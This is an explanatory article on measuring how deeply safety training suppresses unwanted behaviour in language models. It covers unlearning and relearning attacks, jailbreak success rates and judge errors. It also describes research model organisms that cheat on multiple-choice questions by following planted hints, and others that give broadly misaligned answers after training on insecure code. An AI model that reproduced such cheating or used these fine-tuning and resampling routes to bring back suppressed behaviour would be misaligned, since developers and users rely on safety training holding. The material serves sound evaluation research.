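# Measuring how deeply unwanted behavior is suppressed in a model

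## What does it mean for a behavior to be suppressed and not removed?

Developers often train a language model to stop doing something, such as explaining how to make a weapon or praising everything its users write. The training may work on every ordinary test and still leave in place most of what produced the behavior. The behavior is then suppressed rather than removed, and a little further training can bring it back. Suppression depth is the least effort needed to bring it back. Researchers have measured that effort in training steps, in the size of a disturbance to the model's internal state, in computation and in bits. Suppression depth matters in practice because it helps show how far a developer can rely on safety training once other people can alter the model.

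A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and then stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, while processing a particular text. A change to the weights lasts and can affect how the model processes any text, while a change to the activations affects only the computation in progress.

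Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. For one example, the loss is usually −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gave to the correct answer y after the input x. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three bits. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of examples and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. Pretraining repeats this over a huge body of text, and fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples.

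Refusal training is fine-tuning in which the model learns to decline certain requests, either from sample refusals or from a reward for refusing. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or a particular capability. One simple method raises the loss on the unwanted material while lowering it on material the developer wants to keep. Another pushes the activations that the unwanted material produces toward a random direction. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that most unlearning methods for generative AI only make certain outputs less likely, with no guarantee about what stays in the weights. The survey *SoK* (2025) sorts methods by whether their designers intended removal or suppression.

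### Three models with the same answers

Three models could each never write Korean for a different reason. The first never learned it. The second learned it but was then fine-tuned to stop writing it. The third learned it, but some procedure later removed the knowledge. A tester who only asks questions and reads the answers may see no difference.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained one 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another, which they called the oracle, on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages until the gap between the two was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. They also trained a randomly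 initialized network to copy the oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

A test of outputs examines a model at its current weights, but how fast a behavior returns depends on how the outputs change as the weights change. Two models that give the same answers now can still differ greatly in how fast the behavior returns. Testers can also try only a finite number of inputs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that finite input-output tests cannot determine which of several behaviorally equivalent models one has. Access to activations can distinguish some of these models, though the paper does not call this a general solution.

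In some unlearned models, according to *Erase or Hide?* (2025), certain neurons acquire new knowledge that keeps the model from displaying the old knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the weakness of unlearning to the dominant components of a model's internal representations, where later fine-tuning easily reverses the changes unlearning made. The two explanations are compatible, and neither has to hold for every unlearning method.

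A behavior can also be suppressed first and removed later in the same training run. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on English and French passages, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French sentences began to degrade only after that point. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before the degradation, but relearning was markedly harder if they waited until later.

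In experiments with an artificial grammar, where they could track everything, Luo and colleagues traced the two stages, suppression and erasure, to different causes. Their optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. A steady push in one direction moves a weight about ηt after t steps, so the time to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. Random jitter moves it only about η√t, so the same distance takes time proportional to 1/η². The time to suppression scaled as 1/η and the time to lose the representation scaled as 1/η², so tripling the learning rate would bring suppression three times sooner and erasure nine times sooner. This suggests that the training signal causes suppression, while erasure is a slow side effect of noise. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on a narrower slice of the original data, and other kinds of training may behave differently.

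*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict definition of removal. For a fact nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, removal means that the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from chance variation, if the other answer had been true. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) is zero, where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U the unlearning method. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

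Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested for it indirectly. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and checked whether it recovered the remaining fifth. Since the retraining facts gave no information about the others, any that returned must still have been in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried.

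There is a middle ground between full removal and a mere change of outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) includes a level at which unlearning has weakened the knowledge without eliminating it, and partial recovery remains possible. A measure of depth should distinguish such intermediate cases, which a yes-or-no verdict cannot do.

### Why the difference matters

Shallow suppression may be good enough against ordinary use if a company keeps a model on its own servers and lets users send only text. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and no one can recall the copies. A paid fine-tuning service also lets customers fine-tune the model, though with less control. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning methods within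 16 steps.

Fine-tuning can undo suppression even when the person doing it intends no harm. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of keeping knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model: filtering it from the pretraining data, and circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles the activations unwanted material produces. The two gave broadly comparable results on ordinary tests. After further training on general encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models scored as low as before.

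### A definition of suppression depth

To define depth one has to fix a family of interventions F, a cost c and a restoration threshold ρ, the rate of the behavior at which it counts as having returned. Write r(M) for the rate at which a model M shows the behavior on a fixed set of test prompts, and a(M) for the model after intervention a. The suppression depth of M is then

D(M) = min { c(a) : a in F, r(a(M)) ≥ ρ },

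the smallest cost at which any intervention in the family brings the behavior up to the threshold. If none does, the depth is infinite.

The formula is close to one that Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) use for fine-tuning in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They count the weight updates an attack needs to bring the loss down to a threshold, take the minimum over a family of attacks, and set it to infinity if no attack reaches the threshold. They also note that an attacker may prepare the model before the first update, and that the count omits this effort unless someone reports it separately.

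Each choice can change the measured depth greatly. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted very long fine-tuning, yet they answered well as soon as the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Their suppression looks deep if the family of interventions is fine-tuning, but has almost no depth if it is adding text to the prompt. A depth of "45" therefore means little unless it is reported with the intervention used, the units, and how much of the behavior had to return.

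In an invented example, a model calls a user's poem brilliant 80% of the time. Its developer fine-tunes it to be more honest, and the rate drops to 2%. An evaluator sets the restoration threshold at 40%, fine-tunes the model on examples of flattery at one of three learning rates, and measures the flattery rate every 5 steps for up to 500 steps. The evaluator does the same to a control, a model that never learned to flatter.

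| Learning rate | Suppressed model reaches 40% | Control reaches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | not within 500 steps | not within 500 steps |
| Middle | step 120 | step 310 |
| High | step 45 | step 140 |

### What a success or a failure shows

The run at the high learning rate proves that 45 steps are enough, but another learning rate or better examples might need only 20. A successful attempt thus gives an upper bound on the true minimum, and more searching can only lower that bound. Similarly, Che and colleagues observe that the worst behavior an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

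The rate also varies by chance, because the order of the training examples changes from run to run. One run might cross the threshold at step 40 and another at step 55. Evaluators can define the rate as an average over repeated runs or report the spread.

The run at the low learning rate gives a censored reading, because the behavior did not return within the budget and the evaluator could not observe its depth. The term comes from statistics. If a study ends before a patient relapses, for example, researchers know only that the relapse had not happened by then. An evaluator who had tried only the low rate would have reported a depth of "more than 500 steps", which is true of that run but overstates how deeply the behavior is suppressed in the model by a factor of at least eleven.

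O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text and reported substantial resistance throughout. This is impressive because a few hundred steps are usually enough to defeat other safeguards. But they tested only four runs per model with one set of training data, and another method might teach the models the filtered material faster.

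A proven lower bound would need an argument that covers every intervention in the family, including those nobody has tried. Rosati and colleagues show with a counterexample that completely removing the information does not guarantee such a bound. Let the input X be +1 or −1, let the correct answer equal X, and let the model output aX, with its single weight a set to zero. The output is then always zero, so it carries no information about the answer. But one step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right. One step is enough because the input already contained everything the task required, and only the connection to the output was missing. Depth and removal are therefore separate properties, even if they often go together in practice.

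### The models needed for comparison

Relearning time is the number of fine-tuning steps after which unlearned knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger object that without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a given number reflects hidden knowledge or new learning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call the first case eliciting and the second teaching, and propose to distinguish them with a measure in bits.

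Comparing three models makes the step count interpretable. The original model, which still has the behavior, shows how high the rate of the behavior can go. The suppressed model is the one being tested. The control model, which never had the behavior, shows how many training steps it takes to teach the behavior from scratch. In the invented example, the suppressed model needs 45 steps and the control needs 140, which suggests that some of the original flattery survived. If both had needed 45, the count would have shown only how easy flattery is to learn.

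Models often show some of an unwanted behavior before anyone trains it into them. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. It did so on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer, and ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers cut this to 5.9%. But the original model, before any training in cheating, already followed the hint 26.1% of the time. If the behavior counted as restored once the rate rose above 20%, a model at 22% would qualify even though it followed the hint less often than the original model.

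A good control model matches the original in everything except the behavior. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, built such a control for image classifiers with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants through poisoned training images. Their control is a twin trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, but with almost no poisoned images (at most ten, because the benchmark software does not accept zero). They then applied the same backdoor-removal procedures to the twin. Seven of the eight procedures lowered its accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, although it had no backdoor. Without the twin, a reader would have attributed that drop to removing the backdoor. The same caution applies to measuring how deeply a behavior is suppressed, since suppression training may slow down later learning of any kind.

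For knowledge from pretraining, a control requires a second pretraining run on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues did this at 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, but few others can afford to. Somebody also has to decide what to filter. Bogen and colleagues ask, for example, whether removing Spiderman includes removing photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) avoids a second run by using questions about invented authors, whom no model can have read about, as its examples of ignorance. This compares two topics within one model, and the topics may differ in ways other than whether the model has learned about them.

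Even with a control, the comparison can mislead. In one experiment, Rosati and colleagues unlearned a task from a small language model, which then needed 252 steps on average to recover it. A control that had never trained on the task needed only 75 to learn it. Taken at face value, this means the unlearned model had lost the task more thoroughly than a model that never learned it. The researchers then rescaled some of the unlearned model's weights in a way that leaves every output unchanged. In the one run where they tried this, recovery fell from 280 steps to 25. A fair comparison would rescale the control in the same way.

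## Why does a single attack success rate mislead?

Researchers usually test a model's refusals by trying to get past them with techniques called jailbreaks and reporting an attack success rate (ASR). They start from a list of goals, each a request that the model should decline, and make one or more attempts at each goal, for example by rewording the request. A judge, which may be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model, decides whether each response counts as a success. The ASR is the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeded.

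A model can have a low attack success rate even when the behavior is only shallowly suppressed, because the rate depends on the attempts, the goals and the judge as well as on the model. Even an accurate rate doesn't show how much effort an attacker would have needed to reach a higher one.

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among patients in general. Four choices define that probability:

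- The success criterion says which responses count as bad behavior.
- The distribution of goals says which requests the test is meant to represent.
- The conditions say what the attacker knows, can change and can spend.
- The aggregation rule turns the results of several attempts at one goal into a single verdict.

Two ASRs are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate can be meaningfully compared and each test estimates its own probability accurately. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

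Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison of jailbreaks. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 on the chat model Llama 2 13B for their new method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks each token. For each goal, Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses, 8 under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for text to add to the request. It ran for 500 steps per goal, and then the model gave one response. So 0.89 is roughly the probability that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 is the probability that a single response does.

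If each response succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is about 0.98. If the model complies with a goal in one of every hundred responses, the attack will therefore almost always count as a failure in a one-shot test and as a success in a best-of-392 test. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would take the best of 392 strings that the older method produced along the way.

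### What repetition does on its own

To see how much of the gain came from repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting, including different temperatures, which control how random the choice of tokens is. On Llama 2 13B, the one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success probability for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, so many more requests could succeed with enough attempts.

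Two hypothetical models show how large this effect can be. The first always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. The second complies with each of the 100 requests a fifth of the time. Both have a one-shot ASR of 0.2, but over 49 attempts per request, the first model's ASR stays at 0.2 while the second's rises above 0.99.

Repeating a plain request can also work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. They made about 50 attempts per goal with each jailbreak, but took only one response per goal for the baseline, which was the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 responses on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison. The baseline's ASR was 0.83, compared with 0.31 with one response. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 0.88 on the same model. The two teams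 used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are only roughly comparable. The temperature was also unusually high, at 2.0.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. They sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. With one response per request, none of their three automated judges had found any successes. With 100 responses per request, one of the researchers read the answers and, using an informal standard, found at least one success for about 42% of the requests. The researchers hypothesize that safety training may provide "probabilistic suppression", making a behavior rare without ruling it out. Their test does not show what knowledge remains in the weights, but it does show that a single refusal is weak evidence of deep suppression,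 since an attacker may succeed with almost no effort by asking again.

Most jailbreaks also have adjustable settings, and a published ASR often covers only the best configuration. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested one jailbreak in 36 configurations on 100 requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best configuration succeeded on 17% of the requests, but at least one configuration succeeded on 43%. On Mistral 7B, those figures were 81% and 100%, while the average configuration succeeded on only 16%. The best configuration's ASR is therefore higher than a typical run would achieve but lower than a persistent attacker could reach by trying many configurations. Some of the gain from combining configurations may come simply from making 36 attempts instead of one.

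### Goals and judges

An ASR can also mislead because some of the requests it is based on may not be harmful. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also reported an ASR above 0.80 for political activities on two OpenAI models, and took this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's own policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy and found that complying would be a clear violation for one, a borderline case for seven and no violation for two.

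Judges make two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If a is the true success rate with one response per goal, then on average

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet the ASRs differ. Their figures imply these error rates:

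| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR of the judge | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR of the judge | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system A the sum is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. The judge misses more real successes on A and raises more false alarms on B, so B looks less safe. A single judge can make different errors on different models because models differ in how they write. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that two judges often mistook a safe way Claude 2.1 responded for compliance, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

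If the error rates are known, the true rate is a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with error rates estimated from responses that people have also labeled. The correction can be large. With system B's error rates, a model that never misbehaves would have an expected ASR of 0.30, and one that always misbehaves would have an expected ASR of 0.90.

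A judge's error rates on one model or attack may not carry over to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time, one judge was right about 45% of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unaltered requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. These figures probably understate how well judges do on a whole test, because the researchers labeled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. Even so, in one comparison, the attack with the highest ASR, which samples up to 10,000 variants of a request, fell to last place once the researchers corrected for false positives.

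A judge's false positives inflate the ASR most for attacks that sample many responses, because each response is another chance for an error. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of just 1% would report successes on about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts (1 − 0.99^50), even if every response were harmless. In their test with 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a language model that followed written criteria. Some of the responses without a refusal phrase were incoherent. An attack that translates requests into less common languages scored 96.0% with the phrase search and 2.7% with the language model. In many of those cases, the attacked model had only translated the request back into English.

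### One point on a curve

Better goals and judges would make an ASR accurate, but it would still not measure suppression depth, which is the effort needed to bring the behavior back to a set rate. If ASR(K) is the rate after K attempts at each goal, then the depth, measured in attempts, is the smallest K for which ASR(K) reaches the restoration threshold. A single ASR gives the rate at only one K, so it shows only whether the threshold is reached within that many attempts.

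The two invented models both have a one-shot ASR of 0.2, but their depths of suppression are very different. Suppose the restoration threshold is 50%. The model that complies with every request a fifth of the time reaches it on the fourth attempt, since 1 − 0.8^4 is about 0.59. The other model always refuses 80 of the 100 requests, so its success rate stays at 20% however often the attacker repeats them.

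The ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One adds text written by a trained model to the request, and the other changes letters in the request at random. The trained model did better with one attempt per goal, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of goals and the trained model on 75.2%. Nguyen and colleagues saw a ranking reverse when they changed the number of attempts, though they had also changed how one of the attacks searched.

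Attack success rates close to 100% are especially poor at showing differences in effort. On Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues found that random letter changes reached a success rate of 97.6% after 1,000 attempts, and an attack that rewrites the request reached 98.7%. Although these rates differ by only about one percentage point, the random changes needed about 50% more attempts per goal to reach 95% (484 versus 320). The model and the judge were the same, and only the attack differed. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a curve of success against attempts depends on the attack and the judge as well as the model. To compare how deeply two models suppress a behavior, an evaluator would have to use the same attack and judge for both.

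A pass-or-fail result can hide large differences in how long it takes to break each model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, but the time an expert needed to find a widely applicable jailbreak for biological misuse differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker compared recent models from different providers and gave times of about 30 minutes for some and about five hours for others. Expert time is a rough measure, since it depends on the expert and on which methods are already known, but it can show these differences.

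At the low end, ASR is censored at 0, so two models that both score 0 may be very different distances from failing. One of them might show the unwanted behavior after a small change to its activations, which a test made only of prompts would not reveal.

Drawing the whole curve is expensive, so Feng and colleagues tried to predict the far end from the near end. They assume that each goal has its own success probability, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, this gives

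ASR(N) ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α),

where C and α depend on the shape of the distribution. Halving the share of goals that still resist takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is 4 times as many if α is 0.5 and 16 times as many if α is 0.25. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

A simpler method, which treats each goal's observed success rate as its true probability, was off by 12.04 points on average. It fails on goals that rarely succeed. A goal with a success probability of 0.002 has an 82% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, in which case the method treats it as impossible. But the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 86%.

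It is uncertain how far beyond the data such predictions hold. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which success at mathematics problems and at jailbreaks followed a power law, the same general kind of relation as the formula. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the ASR does not follow a clean power law, and uses a different distribution of success probabilities. In tests by Feng and colleagues, predictions ten times beyond the data worked well, but this is weak support for predicting a thousand times beyond it.

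Two attacks with the same number of attempts can also use very different amounts of computation, because one attempt may require only a single response while another may come after hundreds of search steps.

### When a rate is enough

A single ASR is most useful when the threat and the attack budget are fixed. If a company locks an account after ten suspicious requests, it mainly needs to know ASR(10) for the attacks its users are likely to try. The rate after 1,000 attempts matters less, unless attackers can easily open new accounts. A developer can also use it to compare two versions of a model under the same attacks and budget, if the judge's error rates are similar on both.

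Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disputes the claim that safety tests are nearly worthless and calculates how much a clean result can show. Suppose a model gives no harmful response to 520 independent prompts, and we want to know whether its harm rate is p or p/2. The clean result favors the lower rate by a factor of ((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))^520. For p = 1%, the factor is about 14, which is fairly strong evidence. For p = 0.1%, it is only about 1.3, so the same test can be informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones.

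Kaur's argument also explains why a very powerful attack can be a poor measure. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models, its result gives no evidence about whether a model is safe. If it succeeds on 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a failed attack is nine times as likely when the model is safe. An evaluator who wants to rank models should therefore choose an attack budget at which the attack succeeds on some models but not others.

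Red teams attack a system to find its faults, and many of them are not trying to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can serve as an existence proof, in which one clear example shows that the model can produce the behavior. A developer can then start fixing the fault without knowing how common it is. An example can also put an upper limit on suppression depth, but only if the red team records how many attempts or hours it took to find.

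## How much fine-tuning brings the behavior back?

Bringing the behavior back can take from one training step to more than 10,000. A sentence that researchers had edited out of a very small model came back after one step, while larger models trained without any text about a subject still hadn't fully learned it after thousands. Most results fall in between, depending on the fine-tuning data, how long the suppressing training lasted and how much of the behavior has to return.

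### From checkpoints to a curve

To measure suppression depth by fine-tuning, an evaluator starts with a copy of the suppressed model and measures how often the behavior appears on a fixed set of test prompts. The evaluator then fine-tunes the copy, saving versions of it (checkpoints) at intervals, and runs the same test on each one. Plotting the rate of the behavior against the number of training steps, starting from zero, gives the reactivation curve. The onset is the first step at which the curve reaches the restoration threshold. It can differ greatly between models that all pass the ordinary tests.

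Some researchers count examples instead of steps. The number of examples is the number of steps times the batch size, so 2,000 examples take 125 steps with batches of 16 but about 63 with batches of 32. The number of examples is closer to what an attacker would have to collect, but training often passes over the same examples several times, which makes the count higher than the number of distinct examples.

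The onset estimate is only as precise as the spacing of the checkpoints. If the rate is 8% after 500 examples and 35% after 2,000, the model crossed a 20% threshold somewhere in between. Linear interpolation puts the onset near 1,170 examples, but reactivation curves often stay flat for a while and then climb, so the true onset could be far from that estimate. A checkpoint can also cross the threshold by chance when the test has few prompts. An evaluator can guard against this by requiring the next checkpoint to be above the threshold too.

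The fine-tuning data can either show the behavior or have nothing to do with it. Training on examples of the behavior tests whether the suppression holds against someone who wants the behavior back. Training on unrelated data tests whether it survives ordinary use, such as a company adapting the model to its own documents. Examples of the behavior usually bring it back sooner, but the model may be learning it from scratch. If a behavior returns after training on unrelated data, it was probably still in the model, because the data contained no examples of it.

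### A model that cheats when given a hint

He and colleagues measured both kinds of reactivation in two model organisms built from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. One is the cheating model described earlier, which follows a planted hint to a wrong answer. They trained it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which came with a hint naming a wrong option. The hint could be a piece of grading code, a metadata field, an expert's supposed opinion or a system note.

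They measured cheating by the exploit rate. Among the questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, this is the share on which it switches to the planted option when the hint appears. They then used 1,000 new questions with hints to suppress the cheating, and compared several methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on sample answers that ignore the hint and reason their way to the correct option.
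- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each question, correct answers earn a reward and planted ones a penalty, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.
- Prefix-SFT takes the opening of a cheating answer, adds a sentence that changes course, and trains the model on the correct reasoning that follows.
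- PEARL, the researchers' own method, extends GRPO. The model also has to continue from partway through cheating answers, and it earns the reward if it recovers.
- Gradient ascent raises the loss on cheating answers while lowering it on normal ones.

Gradient ascent shows why an evaluator should track general ability as well as the unwanted behavior. It cut the exploit rate of Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, to 0.6%, but the model stopped cheating because it could hardly answer the questions with hints at all, getting only 0.7% of them right.

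The table gives the exploit rates on GPT-OSS-20B for the other four methods, averaged over three runs. The last column comes from separate runs on 6,000 general reasoning examples unrelated to hints.

| Suppression method | Before reactivation | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
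| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

After 500 cheating examples, the rates for all four methods had risen by less than four percentage points, and an evaluator who stopped there might have called the methods durable. After 2,000, three of the rates were above 35%. PEARL's was lower, at 21.8%, but still eleven times its starting rate. Each figure is based on roughly a hundred questions per run, so one question changes a run's rate by about one percentage point. PEARL differs from the other three methods by much more than that, but the differences among those three are not much larger than one question's effect.

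Whether the behavior counts as restored depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, all four methods have an onset between 500 and 2,000 examples. At 26.1%, the original model's exploit rate before any training in cheating, PEARL gives a censored reading and the other three still have an onset. At 48.2%, halfway between the exploit rates of the original model and the cheating one, the behavior has not returned under any method.

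Those figures lack a control, which would be the original model trained on the same cheating examples. The training that produced the cheating model is a rough substitute. It took the original from 26.1% to 70.3% with 2,000 examples, each seen three times. The suppressed models reached at most 36% after 2,000 examples, so they do not appear to have relearned cheating any faster than the original learned it. The comparison is loose because the runs may have differed in how often they repeated the examples.

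The ranking of methods also depended on the model. On Qwen3-4B, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning were level at about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the model suppressed by supervised fine-tuning cheated less. A curve that stops at 500 examples can therefore miss a difference that appears later. He and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning did well because its sample answers dealt directly with the hint, so the method could target the exact trigger. This does not explain why PEARL did better on the larger model, where the sample answers were similar. On GPT-OSS-20B, the ranking mostly stayed the same when the researchers changed the learning rate.

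Unrelated training had a weaker effect. On GPT-OSS-20B, it roughly doubled the exploit rate for each of the three methods tested, but every rate stayed well below the original model's 26.1%. On Qwen3-4B, it raised the rate only from 3.9% to 4.5% for supervised fine-tuning and from 1.6% to 4.0% for PEARL. GRPO had failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving it with an exploit rate of 74.8% and poor accuracy even without hints. Training that model on the unrelated reasoning examples cut its exploit rate to 5.2%, so further training can also suppress a behavior it doesn't target.

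### A model that misbehaves everywhere

The second model organism has no trigger. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each. GPT-4o-mini judged 29.5% of the answers misaligned. Since there was no hint to train against, they suppressed the model's behavior by training it on 500 general safety prompts and good answers to them, written by Claude Opus 4.6.

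They then fine-tuned each suppressed model on insecure code again, for up to 18,000 examples, or three passes through the data. This time they also gave the original model the same training, as a proper control. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. GRPO and PEARL here began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Self-recognition training, a method from other researchers, teaches a model to recognize its own writing.

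| Model | 0 examples | 2,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 | Reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 24.2% | 26.5% | by 2,000 |
| Self-recognition training | 5.2% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 23.5% | 25.7% | by 2,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 11.4% | 14.8% | by 6,000 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 10.4% | 12.5% | by 12,000 |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.3% | not within 18,000 |
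| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% | not within 18,000 |

He and colleagues call the suppression from supervised fine-tuning fragile, and it is more fragile than the suppression from PEARL. It still looks sturdy next to the control, though. After 2,000 examples, the original model gave misaligned answers 13.3% of the time, against 7.2% for a model that had once been misaligned and then had supervised fine-tuning. If much of the old misalignment had remained easy to bring back, we would expect the suppressed model to become misaligned faster than the original. The safety examples probably gave it some protection that the original lacked. Separating that protection from any remaining misalignment would require another control, in which the original model goes through the same safety training without ever having seen the insecure code.

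PEARL generates up to three times as many answers during training as ordinary GRPO, which could have explained its lead. When GRPO generated as many answers per prompt as PEARL, and neither method had the initial supervised round, 1.50% of GRPO's answers were misaligned after 18,000 examples, compared with 0.12% of PEARL's. The extra computation accounts for only part of the difference.

The onset also depends on the judge. PEARL had used GPT-4o-mini's scores as its reward, so the model might have learned to score well with that judge specifically. Three other models therefore graded the answers too, and PEARL's rate stayed below 1.5% with all of them. But the curves for the other methods changed shape. Under one of the new judges, a large Qwen model, the GRPO model gave 12.75% misaligned answers after 500 examples, 4.25% after 2,000 and 6.50% after 18,000. With a threshold of 10%, GRPO's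 onset would be at 500 examples under this judge, but it never reached the threshold under GPT-4o-mini. A rate that crosses the threshold once and then drops back is weak evidence that the behavior has returned.

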